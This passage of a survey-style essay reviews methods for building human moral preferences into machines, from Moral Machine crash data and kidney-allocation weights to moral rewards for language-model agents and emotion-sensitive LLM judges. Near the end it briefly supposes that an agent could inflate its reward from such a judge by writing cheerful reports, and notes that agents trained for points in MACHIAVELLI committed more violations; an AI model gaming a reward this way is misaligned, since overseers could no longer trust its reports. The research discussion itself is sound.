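The running average is hard to justify as a way of making moral decisions. It combines all six features, and by the last of a country's 310 dilemmas it supplied 93 per cent of the final score. The choice between a person and a pet therefore depended mostly on earlier dilemmas, many of them about age or fitness. Averaging can still improve the misalignment score because it makes decisions less extreme. As the coin-tossing car shows, and Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge, the formula gives better scores to less extreme decisions.

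They also tested whether the panel needed to come from the right country. Using a random or very different country's profile raised misalignment by at most 0.003 on one model and by about 0.02 on another, so hardly any of the first model's improvement depended on using the right country. For two of the seven models, the adjusted preferences still correlated negatively with the human ones. These models were closer to people overall but ranked the six preferences wrongly.

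### Who answered, and what they could not say

All these targets depend on the original survey, whose respondents chose to visit the website. Like the people who answered the site's trolley cases, they were mostly young, male and college-educated. When Awad and colleagues reweighted the American answers to match the population's age, gender, income and education, nearly all the effects kept their direction and order. They did this only for the United States, and reweighting can't correct for other differences between people who enjoy such a website and the rest of the population.

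"The Moral Machine Experiment" suggests that its sample resembles the people most likely to buy driverless cars early. That makes the data more useful for predicting sales, but many of the people such a car might hit will never buy one.

Some national figures are also imprecise. A country with 101 respondents who each completed one session would supply about 200 answers about age, and its age effect would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.12.

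A more basic objection is that respondents had to choose a victim. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should be programmed. Half had to choose between two groups, and their answers closely matched the worldwide results of the Moral Machine. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. When people had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9 per cent chose it.

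Bigman and Gray reworded this option in a second study to check whether people had chosen it only because it didn't mention killing. In the new wording, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8) and social status (84.7). The exception was legality, where 53.1 per cent preferred to save people who were obeying the law. In a third study, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considered who they were.

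Bigman and Gray also imagine the website making people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

In *Reply to*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues agree that the measurement method affects the results, but object to the wording of the new questions. The options for unequal treatment mentioned killing, while the first version of the equal option did not, although it could also have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. The rewording in the second study reduced support for equality by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

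In unpublished Moral Machine data, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders after a session to show how much each feature should matter, and could set any slider to the midpoint to treat both groups equally. The preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. For gender, fitness and social status, the most common setting was equal treatment, although the same users' choices in the dilemmas had favoured people of higher status.

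Each slider started at an estimate of the user's preference from the dilemmas, so the sliders are not a neutral test either. That should have made it harder for the status preference to disappear, so the result for status is convincing. Age remains disputed, since about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted the young and old treated equally, while the slider users clearly favoured the young.

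This matters for the scores above because they use the forced choices as their target. In the table's hypothetical country, a model that gave no weight to status, as people say they want, would save the higher-status group half the time, and the formula would penalise it for falling short of 0.65.

Awad and colleagues argued in 2018 that policymakers should know what the public thinks before they decide. For example, a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain that choice when a driverless car kills a child to save an adult. The researchers also warned that policymakers shouldn't treat the survey data as the final word, and that public preferences needn't be the main basis for policy.

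### Local preferences, a common floor or a fair procedure

A manufacturer can't decide what to do just from knowing that countries disagree. Suppose it sells the same car in two countries, and that in forced choices people save an executive over a homeless person 70 per cent of the time in the more unequal country and 60 per cent of the time in the other. Many would call this preference discriminatory in both countries.

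The manufacturer could match local preferences. The people who share the roads with these cars live with the consequences of the settings, and a single worldwide setting would impose one population's values on everyone else. Dao-Sy and colleagues make a similar argument about language models, whose default answers resemble those of people in rich Western countries. But this policy would put homeless people at greater risk than executives in both countries, and at the greatest risk where inequality is worst. If inequality helps to produce the preference, the cars would add to the disadvantage that produced it.

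Most respondents rejected the status preference when they could do so with the sliders, so a defender of local preferences could argue that a car matching their considered views would ignore status. That is the right result, but it depends on what those respondents happened to think. If people in some country still favoured executives after reflection, the car would have to do the same. National averages can also hide minority views, and Dao-Sy and colleagues warn that a method like theirs could encode a harmful majority view.

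Another policy is to set a floor of rights that applies everywhere and follow local preferences only above it. This floor would work as a hard constraint, and it is easy to test for social status. An inspector would swap the executive and the homeless person in a simulated crash, change nothing else, and check that the car still steered the same way. Bigman and Gray appeal to such a floor when they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the German ban on using personal features. Rights are meant to protect people whom a majority might be willing to sacrifice, so a survey showing what the majority prefers can't justify removing those rights.

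It is hard to decide which features belong on the list. Status is easy because hardly anyone openly defends the preference. Age is much harder, since the German rule prohibits using it but the slider users strongly supported doing so. Legality is harder still, because even Bigman and Gray's participants were almost evenly divided. A floor that covers every disputed feature leaves countries little to decide, but one that covers only undisputed features doesn't resolve the disagreements that made it necessary.

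The third option is to use a fair procedure. Awad and colleagues call for a "global conversation". Dao-Sy and colleagues want the people affected to help decide when a population's preferences should guide a machine. People who will never agree about age might accept a decision they had a say in. A public debate also gives them a chance to hear objections and change their minds, which they are less likely to do while answering questions about 13 crashes.

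But people can also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. The number of Moral Machine respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If every respondent had one vote, the country with the most respondents would outvote the one with the fewest by more than 4,000 to one. Weighting countries equally would instead give each respondent in the smaller group over 4,000 times the influence of one in the larger group.

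A fair vote might also favour executives over homeless people. Anyone who would reject that result already believes in a floor for at least one feature. A supporter of fair procedures could answer that a procedure is fair only if it gives everyone equal standing, which a rule valuing executives' lives more highly denies to homeless people. This is a good reason to exclude status before the vote, but doing so sets a floor.

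The most defensible policy therefore seems to be a short set of minimum rules that bar cars everywhere from considering social status, with a public procedure in each country to decide whether features such as age and legal crossing should count. A car could then treat a jaywalker differently in two countries, but a person's homelessness could not affect its decision in either.

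## Learning one rule from many people's choices: crash votes and kidney exchange

People disagree about whether age or jaywalking should matter in a crash. They can't vote on every case, because a car can meet millions of different dilemmas and has no time to hold a vote before a crash. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed using models of the voters to predict how they would vote. Their program learns each person's preferences from a few choices, then combines the results into one formula that a car can apply immediately. They intend it as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't specify what to do.

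### A vote among 1.3 million models

The data came from the Moral Machine website and consisted of 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The program describes each possible outcome of a crash with 23 numbers. Most count the characters of one type, such as girls, female doctors or dogs. The others record the total number of characters, whether they are in the car, and whether they are crossing legally.

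Each voter has a weight, β, for each of the 23 numbers, and the value of an outcome x to that voter is:

value of x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₃x₂₃ + random noise

The noise allows for people who don't always answer in the same way. It follows a bell curve, scaled so that the probability of choosing x over another outcome z is:

P(x over z) = Φ(value of x − value of z, both without noise)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number. The probability that the voter chooses x is 0.69 if x is worth 0.5 more than z, and 0.84 if x is worth 1 more. For each voter, the program finds the weights that make that person's actual choices most likely. It then averages the 1.3 million sets of weights. In an emergency, the car uses the average weights to calculate the value of each option and picks the option with the highest value.

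Different voting rules can elect different winners. Plurality voting counts only first places, for example, while the Borda count gives points for every place in a voter's ranking. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their model the choice of rule hardly matters. If option a has a higher average value than option b, then any ranking with a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b swapped. The option with the highest average value therefore wins or ties under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in somebody's ranking. This means the car can find a winner by comparing a few sums, without counting ballots.

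They also prove that the Borda winner stays the same when losing options are removed. In ordinary elections, it can change. Suppose half the voters rank five options in the order x, u, v, y, w, and the other half in the order y, w, x, u, v. With 4 points for first place and 0 for last, x beats y by 6 points to 5 for every two voters. If u and v are removed, first place is worth 2 points and y beats x by 3 to 2. A car that chose this way could switch from one manoeuvre to another because it had ruled out two others that it would not have chosen anyway.

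In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged formula agreed with a full simulated vote 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. These figures measure agreement with the models the formula summarises, not with real people. The formula and the vote can differ. In an invented example, four voters each value option A 0.5 more than option B, and a fifth values it 3 less. Each of the four votes for A with a probability of 0.69 and the fifth almost never does, so A wins about 55 per cent of the simulated vote. But the average difference in value is (4 × 0.5 − 3) / 5 = −0.2, so the formula picks B. The fifth voter's large number reflects only how consistently this person answers, so the formula gives more influence to people who answer consistently, whether or not they care more.

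Each person's model is probably poor, since it estimates 23 weights from only 14 answers. In a test with simulated voters and 20 features, elections using the learned models produced the right winner 74.6 per cent of the time after 30 answers per voter, and 88.2 per cent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some visitors to the website were badly informed or hasty, but expect much of this noise to average out. They also point to a project on distributing donated food, in which many participants answered up to 100 questions and the models predicted roughly 90 per cent of their choices.

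### One weight for each kind of patient

Several countries use computer programs to find the best set of donor swaps in a kidney exchange, and sometimes two sets are equally good. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used the public's judgments to break such ties.

The researchers first asked 100 people to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Eighty people said that age ought to count, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Fifty-three named health-related behaviour such as diet or drug use, and 44 named other aspects of health. Only 18 named the next most common feature, having dependents, so the researchers kept just the first three. They gave each feature two values, making eight patient profiles, and asked another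 289 people to choose between the two profiles in each of the 28 possible pairs.

A standard statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, converts such choices into one weight, w, per profile:

P(i chosen over j) = w of i / (w of i + w of j)

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
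| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that 1 / (1 + 0.236) = 81 per cent of people would choose the first patient over the second. The ratio of the weights reflects how many people agree, not how much they think is at stake, so it doesn't show that saving the first patient is four times as important. If nearly everyone slightly preferred one patient, the ratio would be enormous.

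Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version in which each feature has a separate effect. In that version, skin cancer multiplies a patient's weight by 0.29, heavy drinking by 0.13 and being 70 by 0.089. (The published table lists several of these weights against the wrong profiles. The factors given here multiply out correctly and match the survey's ranking.)

### Two small exchanges

The program first finds the largest number of patients that any plan can save. Among the plans that save this number, it picks the one with the highest total weight.

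Suppose the patient in pair 1 has blood type A and a donor with type B, while the patients in pairs 2 and 3 have type B and donors with type A. Pair 1 can swap with only one of the other pairs, so either swap saves two people. Patient 2, who is 30, rarely drinks and has skin cancer in remission, has a weight of 0.236. Patient 3, who is 70, rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy, has a weight of 0.070. Patient 1 receives a kidney in either case, so only the other two weights affect the choice, and the program picks pair 2.

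Now suppose there are four pairs.

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Patient's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O | 0.236 |
| 2 | O | A | 0.003 |
| 3 | A | AB | 0.003 |
| 4 | O | AB | 1.000 |

Pairs 1, 2 and 3 can form a three-way exchange, in which donor 1 gives to patient 2, donor 2 to patient 3 and donor 3 to patient 1. Alternatively, pairs 1 and 4 can swap. Pair 1 can take part in only one exchange, so the program has to choose. The three-way exchange has a total weight of 0.242 and the swap 1.236. A program that maximised total weight would choose the swap and save two people instead of three. Under the rule of Freedman and colleagues, the program cannot use the weights to decide here, and it chooses the three-way exchange.

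They impose this restriction because the survey asked people to choose between single patients, never between groups of different sizes. The restriction also limits the damage from treating the weights as if they measured the value of saving someone.

Even so, breaking ties had a large effect on which patients found a match. Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. About 62 per cent of pairs found a match whether or not the weights were used. The rate was much the same for every profile without the weights, but using them meant that patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all of the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough possible swaps whatever the patient's profile.

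The researchers then replaced the weights with 1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on, in the same order, and the results barely changed. The ranking therefore mattered much more than the size of the weights. This is reassuring if the exact weights are unreliable, but it also means that a trivial preference can affect a patient's chances about as much as a strong one.

### The same question on another day

Both systems assume that people would give the same answers if asked again. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people which patient should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and features in a different order. The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people.

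In one of the repeated questions, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years, could work 20 hours a week and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited three years, could work 40 hours a week and is obese. Overall, people chose patient A 52.9 per cent of the time. On average, they departed from their more common answer 13.6 per cent of the time. The rates were 12.1 and 14.2 per cent for the other two controversial questions, and 1 per cent or less for three easy ones. Because the rate counts departures from a person's more common answer, it can't exceed 50 per cent even for someone who tosses a coin, so 14 per cent is more inconsistent than it would be on a scale that ran to 100.

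Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. On the question above, people took an average of 13.7 seconds over answers that departed from their usual one and 9.1 seconds over the rest. They changed their answers most often when a model of their own preferences gave the two patients similar scores. They may have been indifferent in those cases, but Boerstler and colleagues point out that the choice still matters to the patients. Answers are also least reliable in these close cases, which are the most useful for learning where a person draws the line.

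Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction 79.6 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than models of two different people (73.4 per cent). Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting, since agreement was only 88.6 per cent even for artificial respondents who followed one fixed rule without mistakes.

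A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found much the same. The 404 people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. One kind of model, trained separately for each person, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

Some people in that study came to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case a program should learn from their early answers, or working out what they really thought, in which case it should learn from the late ones. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show which explanation is right. Averaging over many people tends to cancel out random changes, but not a shift that many people make in the same direction.

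### What a weighted sum leaves out

A model can also be wrong about people whose answers never change. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney and why. Ten of them used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Two thought child dependents mattered only if the children or the patient were young.

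A weighted sum gets such people's choices wrong in predictable ways. Suppose someone treats having any dependents, however many, as equivalent to five extra years of life. A program trained only on this person's choices between patients with no dependents and patients with one will learn a weight of five years per dependent. Now suppose one patient has three dependents and would gain 10 years, and another has one dependent and would gain 18. Both have dependents, so the person would choose the second, who would gain more years. The program scores them at 10 + 15 = 25 and 18 + 5 = 23, and selects the first.

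Freedman and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every profile its own weight. That is easy with eight profiles, but eight features of four values each would produce 65,536. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) offer a compromise. Their program first learns how each person transforms each feature, such as turning the number of dependents into a yes or no, and then combines the results with a fixed rule. On kidney decisions it was at least as accurate as earlier models, and people can check whether the rules it learned match their own.

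Better models wouldn't remove all the difficulty. Four of the 20 people interviewed changed their opinions as they talked, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. One chose a patient with a dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A data set that records only choices would not distinguish that answer from a confident one.

### Majorities that always win

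Suppose 60 per cent of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, 40 per cent would give it to the older, and everyone is equally consistent. The average favours the younger patient, so the program chooses the younger one every time, rather than in 60 per cent of cases, and the older patient never gets the kidney. Boerstler and colleagues, citing *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), warn that combining preferences can dilute minority opinions when people differ enough.

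One remedy would be to break ties by a lottery weighted by the shares of opinion, so that the older patient received the kidney 40 per cent of the time. Such a lottery would be a bad way for a car to choose between a child and a dog, but it is easier to defend when both patients have a serious claim. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a different remedy, summarising the voters as a few groups instead of one average. Their proof would then no longer apply, and somebody would have to choose a voting rule after all.

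Asking a language model instead of the public could make the problem worse. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models from 2024 and 2025 the same 14 kidney questions that people had answered in an earlier study. People had been divided, with 17.3 per cent of their answers going against the majority choice. Eight models each answered all the questions 60 times and gave nearly the same answers every time, with only 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of answers differing from the majority choice. The models also rarely chose to toss a coin when they had that option, though further training on a small number of human decisions made them more likely to do so.

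### Filtering for bias

A program that learns from people's choices will also learn their prejudices. Freedman and colleagues dealt with this by controlling which features people saw. Most participants in the first survey did not consider race an acceptable factor, so the profiles in the second survey didn't mention it and the weights could not depend on it directly. But the program could still disadvantage a racial group if a feature it uses, such as drinking or poor health, is more common in that group.

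The voting system's character types distinguish men from women and executives from other adults, and many people would want to exclude these features. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that including them may be contentious. In a weighted sum, an engineer could later remove a preference between men and women by giving male and female characters the same weight, but this is harder in a model whose features interact.

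The main objection to filtering is that it replaces the public's judgment with the researcher's. Freedman and colleagues have a partial answer, because they let the public choose the features and people often reject their own biases when they notice them. But a majority also decided what counted as a bias, so a public vote on features can remove only the prejudices that most people disown. In the first survey, ten people said that age should not count, but 80 outvoted them. Several people Keswani and colleagues interviewed also worried about age discrimination, and one noted that obesity can be linked to poverty.

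### The committee as the alternative

Defenders of these methods can reply that human allocation has the same faults. Freedman and colleagues describe the weights in existing kidney exchanges as often opaque and set ad hoc by committees. Committee members presumably have biases and change their minds too, and nobody publishes how often they do. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument by Conitzer and others that combining many people's views may produce a morally better system than any one person's, because individual mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

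This is a good reply to anyone who compares the program with a perfectly fair and consistent doctor. It is weaker when most people share a mistake, because averaging preserves it. A single program also applies its mistakes everywhere, whereas a patient who does badly under one hospital's committee might do better under another's. The studies of stability tested members of the public with no stake in the decision, so they don't show that transplant doctors are equally inconsistent. Of the 20 people interviewed, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight.

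### Asking about results instead of patients

Respondents to Freedman and colleagues' survey compared individual patients. Nobody told them that their answers would make some patients nearly twice as likely as others to find a match. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should ask people what they want an allocation system to achieve, then use a program to calculate which patients to choose.

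Their questions compare two sets of results for a whole country. In one, the second option would mean 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities. The program chooses each new question based on the person's earlier answers, to narrow down their weights quickly. Twenty-six people from academic communities answered about 40 questions each, and their average weights were as follows.

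| Result | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donated heart | 0.37 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 |
| Chance of a transplant within a year | 0.12 |
| Transplants for patients who are hard to match biologically | 0.10 |
| Transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 |
| Shorter distance for the heart to travel | 0.04 |

When people answered ten further questions, their own weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers. For the 13 people who had also explained their reasons in writing, the weights predicted 82.3 per cent, while language models that read those explanations predicted at most 79.2 per cent. A weighted sum therefore seems to work better for national results than the kidney interviews suggest, although this test involved very few people.

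Zilberstein and colleagues then trained a program to allocate hearts by the average weights and tested it on American records from April to December 2019. They compared its score with the best possible score for a planner who knew the future. The current American policy reached 66 per cent of that best score and the new one 95 per cent. But a simple policy of giving each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years reached 92 per cent, so most of the improvement didn't require a survey. The survey mainly improved fairness. Among patients from disadvantaged communities, 66.2 per cent received a transplant under the new policy, compared with 60.8 per cent under the simple one.

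The score also uses the average preferences of the same 26 people, who disagreed widely. The weight on patients who are hard to match biologically averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have cared about it far more than the rest. People can express a view only on the results the researchers list. Someone who thinks it wrong to pass over heavy drinkers could say so when comparing two patients, but none of the six results involves drinking.

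## Moral terms in the reward: from economic games to language-model agents

Zilberstein and colleagues surveyed people to find the weights for their allocation policy. Economists have also proposed utility functions that already contain a moral term, so a programmer could train a machine on one of these without a survey. One is *homo moralis*, which Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 2013. An agent of this type cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. The second part is a version of Immanuel Kant's demand that we act only on rules we could want everyone to follow, and its weight is κ (kappa):

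utility = (1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A selfish player defects whatever the other does. If a *homo moralis* player expects cooperation, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches 0.5. If the player expects defection, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is at least as good once κ reaches one third.

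An agent with a κ of 0.4 would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, the opposite of what most people would call fair. This happens because defecting gains 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector, while the moral term is the same in both cases.

A sequential version of the game, in which the second player sees the first player's move, can avoid this. The agent chooses a whole strategy and considers what would happen if everyone followed it. If everyone cooperated when moving first and answered cooperation with cooperation, nobody would defect. A plan to punish defectors would therefore not lower the moral term, and it would protect the agent against people with other strategies.

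### Training a language model on the formula

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to follow this formula. Before training, the model cooperated far more than people do and barely responded to changes in the payoffs. It cooperated a lot whether the prompt told it to be self-interested or moral.

They made two versions, a "rational" agent with a κ of 0 and a "moral" agent with a κ of 0.5. Each learned from 400 examples of the sequential prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs between 0 and 100. For each example, a program calculated the best strategy, assuming that opponents cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment. Both versions learned to reproduce the calculation as well as the answer. In 80 per cent of the examples, other motives such as altruism would have led to a different strategy,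 so the examples indicated one particular utility function.

The table shows how often each player cooperated, and the κ that best fitted its choices across three kinds of game.

| | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 0.30 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Returns cooperation | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Cooperates after a defection | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
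| Estimated κ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The moral agent's κ ended up fairly close to its target. The rational agent's κ rose to 0.17 when it should have been 0, which makes it more Kantian than people by this measure. It also always opened by cooperating, although defecting would have earned it more, given its stated beliefs about opponents. Lu and colleagues suggest that cooperation was the best opening in too many of its training examples.

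The researchers chose the value of 0.5. With the human estimate of 0.10, the moral term would be too weak to produce cooperation in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

In one game the moral agent reciprocated cooperation only 32 per cent of the time. Two players who cooperated got 45 each, while a player who exploited a cooperator got 90 and left the other with 10. If everyone exploited cooperative first movers, players would average 50, since each is equally likely to move first or second. The formula therefore ranks universal exploitation above universal cooperation, although few people would consider exploitation the moral choice.

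The agents followed the formula less well in games they had not trained on. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and if the other rejects the offer, both get 10. Accepting an offer of 15 points is better than rejecting it at any value of κ, but the moral agent accepted such offers only 2 per cent of the time and the rational agent never did.

In another test, two copies of the moral agent set prices as competing firms. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.47, and a price of 1.93 would maximise their joint profit. A firm that considers what would happen if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more than 1.47. But under a prompt that encouraged competition, the moral agents often charged slightly less than 1.47, which doesn't follow from the formula.

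### Crash dilemmas as a test

Lu and colleagues also tested the agents on crash dilemmas. They refer to the Moral Machine but took their questions from a 2016 survey by Bonnefon and colleagues. In the first set, a car must kill either its passenger or ten pedestrians. Both trained agents and the original GPT-4o always said that saving the pedestrians was the moral choice, so these answers cannot show what the training changed.

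In the second set, the agent rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to buy a car that saves the most lives or one that protects its passengers. It had to imagine itself in the car with either a family member or a coworker.

| Car and companion | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves most lives, family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
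| Protects passengers, family member | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the moral agent applies the same rule to everyone, because its answers hardly depended on who was in the car. But GPT-4o's answers had been much the same before training. The rational agent's answers did change, but not toward self-interest. It was a passenger in every version, yet it expressed almost no interest in the car that would protect it. These results are therefore weak evidence that either utility function carried over to crashes.

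### Moral rewards in repeated games

Lu and colleagues showed their model the right answers. In reinforcement learning, a model instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to earn more. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used this method on Gemma 2, a small model with two billion parameters. It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 3 each, mutual defection paid 1 each, and a lone defector got 4 while the other player got 0. They compared two moral rewards:

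rule-based reward = −ξ if the agent defects after its opponent cooperated, otherwise 0

welfare-based reward = the agent's points + the opponent's points

Here ξ (xi) is a penalty the researchers choose. The welfare-based reward favours cooperating even with an opponent who always defects, because cooperating adds 2 points to the total whatever the opponent does. The rule-based reward neither penalises nor rewards retaliation.

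A third version added the agent's own points to the rule-based reward, so the rule became a weighted penalty. Defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating in any single round, so an agent that ignored later rounds would follow the rule only if ξ was above 1.

Tennant and colleagues report that the model learned moral strategies with these rewards, even after they had trained it to be selfish. Some of the strategies carried over to other games. According to a summary of *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, the rule-based strategy carried over better than the welfare-based one across four games.

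*MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were too similar to show real generalisation. This seems right, since every game gave the model a small table of points. The main training prompt also asked which action would score the most points. When a moral reward favoured a lower-scoring action, the model was learning to answer that question wrongly, so it may have learned to disregard instructions as well as to cooperate.

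*Pedagogical Games* reports a harder test, in which a model trained only on numerical games, with no moral language, was placed in unrelated interactive environments. Harmful actions fell by up to 35 per cent, but only after training on repeated public goods games, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, and only when the games' difficulty suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity did not carry over. The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, so it may be a poor way to train agents that will work in other settings.

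### Labelled harms

A program can calculate welfare in a game by adding up points. An agent that writes software or negotiates a contract has no points to add up, so somebody has to label which actions are harmful. Pan and colleagues did this in 2023 for MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes. The labels record whether an action breaks a moral rule, such as those against killing, stealing and deception, whether it reduces other characters' well-being, and how much power it gives the agent.

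Pan and colleagues used such labels to build an "artificial conscience", which lowers the value that an agent assigns to a harmful action during training:

adjusted value = estimated future points − λ, if the predicted harm is above γ

A classifier, which is a language model trained on labelled scenes, predicts the harm. Somebody has to choose both the penalty λ and the threshold γ. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the agent's training alone and adjust its choices afterwards:

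probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

When α is 0, the agent acts as it was trained to, and when α is 1, the classifier makes every choice. Both methods were tested on ten games. In the table, a violation score of 100 means the agent committed as many violations as one that chose at random.

| Agent | Points | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0 | 100 |
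| Trained only for points | 29.7 | 162 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 |
| Adjusted afterwards, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Adjusted afterwards, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Training for points alone increased violations by 62 per cent over random play. The artificial conscience removed most of this increase and lowered the score by only about 7 per cent. On these totals, the artificial conscience looks like the better method, since the agent with an α of 1 earned no more points than random play.

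The later adjustment has the advantage of targeting a particular harm without retraining the agent. The last two rows average over agents that each avoided a different kind of harm. With an α of 1, violations of the rule against killing fell to 50, compared with 102 for the artificial conscience.

A target this narrow can miss other harms. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and supplies but leave him alive. An agent that avoids only killing would rob him. The violation score has a similar weakness because it counts the scenes in which the agent broke a rule, so a theft adds as much as a murder.

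The classifiers' average accuracy was 88.8 per cent, and they caught 89.6 per cent of the harms they were looking for. When harm is rare, however, most of the penalties can still be mistakes. If 50 of 1,000 actions are harmful, a classifier that catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 11 per cent of the harmless ones will flag 45 harmful actions and about 105 harmless ones. Mujtaba and colleagues also left disputed cases out of the training data, using only examples on which the human labellers agreed.

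### Learned judges and the wording of a case

Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues released in 2021 and published in 2025, is a more general judge. It was trained on people's verdicts about everyday situations, so it can produce verdicts on cases that nobody has labelled. Its accuracy measures only agreement with people's verdicts, so LaCroix's objection to survey benchmarks applies here too. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by Talat and colleagues that models trained on moral datasets may absorb the biases of the people who labelled the data.

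A judge that supplies a reward also has to respond to the right features of a case. Saim and Jiang tested this by adding emotions to descriptions of everyday conflicts from an online forum. "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version and began with "Feeling remorse" in another. Seven language models rated the acceptability of each action on a scale from 1 to 7.

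Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The effect was largest in Qwen-3-8B, where positive emotions added 1.21 points and negative ones subtracted 1.15, and much smaller in GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash. In a second dataset, which paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, the added emotion reversed a model's ranking in up to 20 per cent of cases. People who rated the same kinds of descriptions showed no systematic shift. If a judge like this supplied the reward, an agent that wrote its own reports could get a higher reward by sounding cheerful.

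Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed features that are more plausibly relevant. In one of their dilemmas, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. Different versions of such dilemmas spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the agent's family. The researchers measured each effect as follows:

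shift = P(break the rule, changed version) − P(break the rule, original version)

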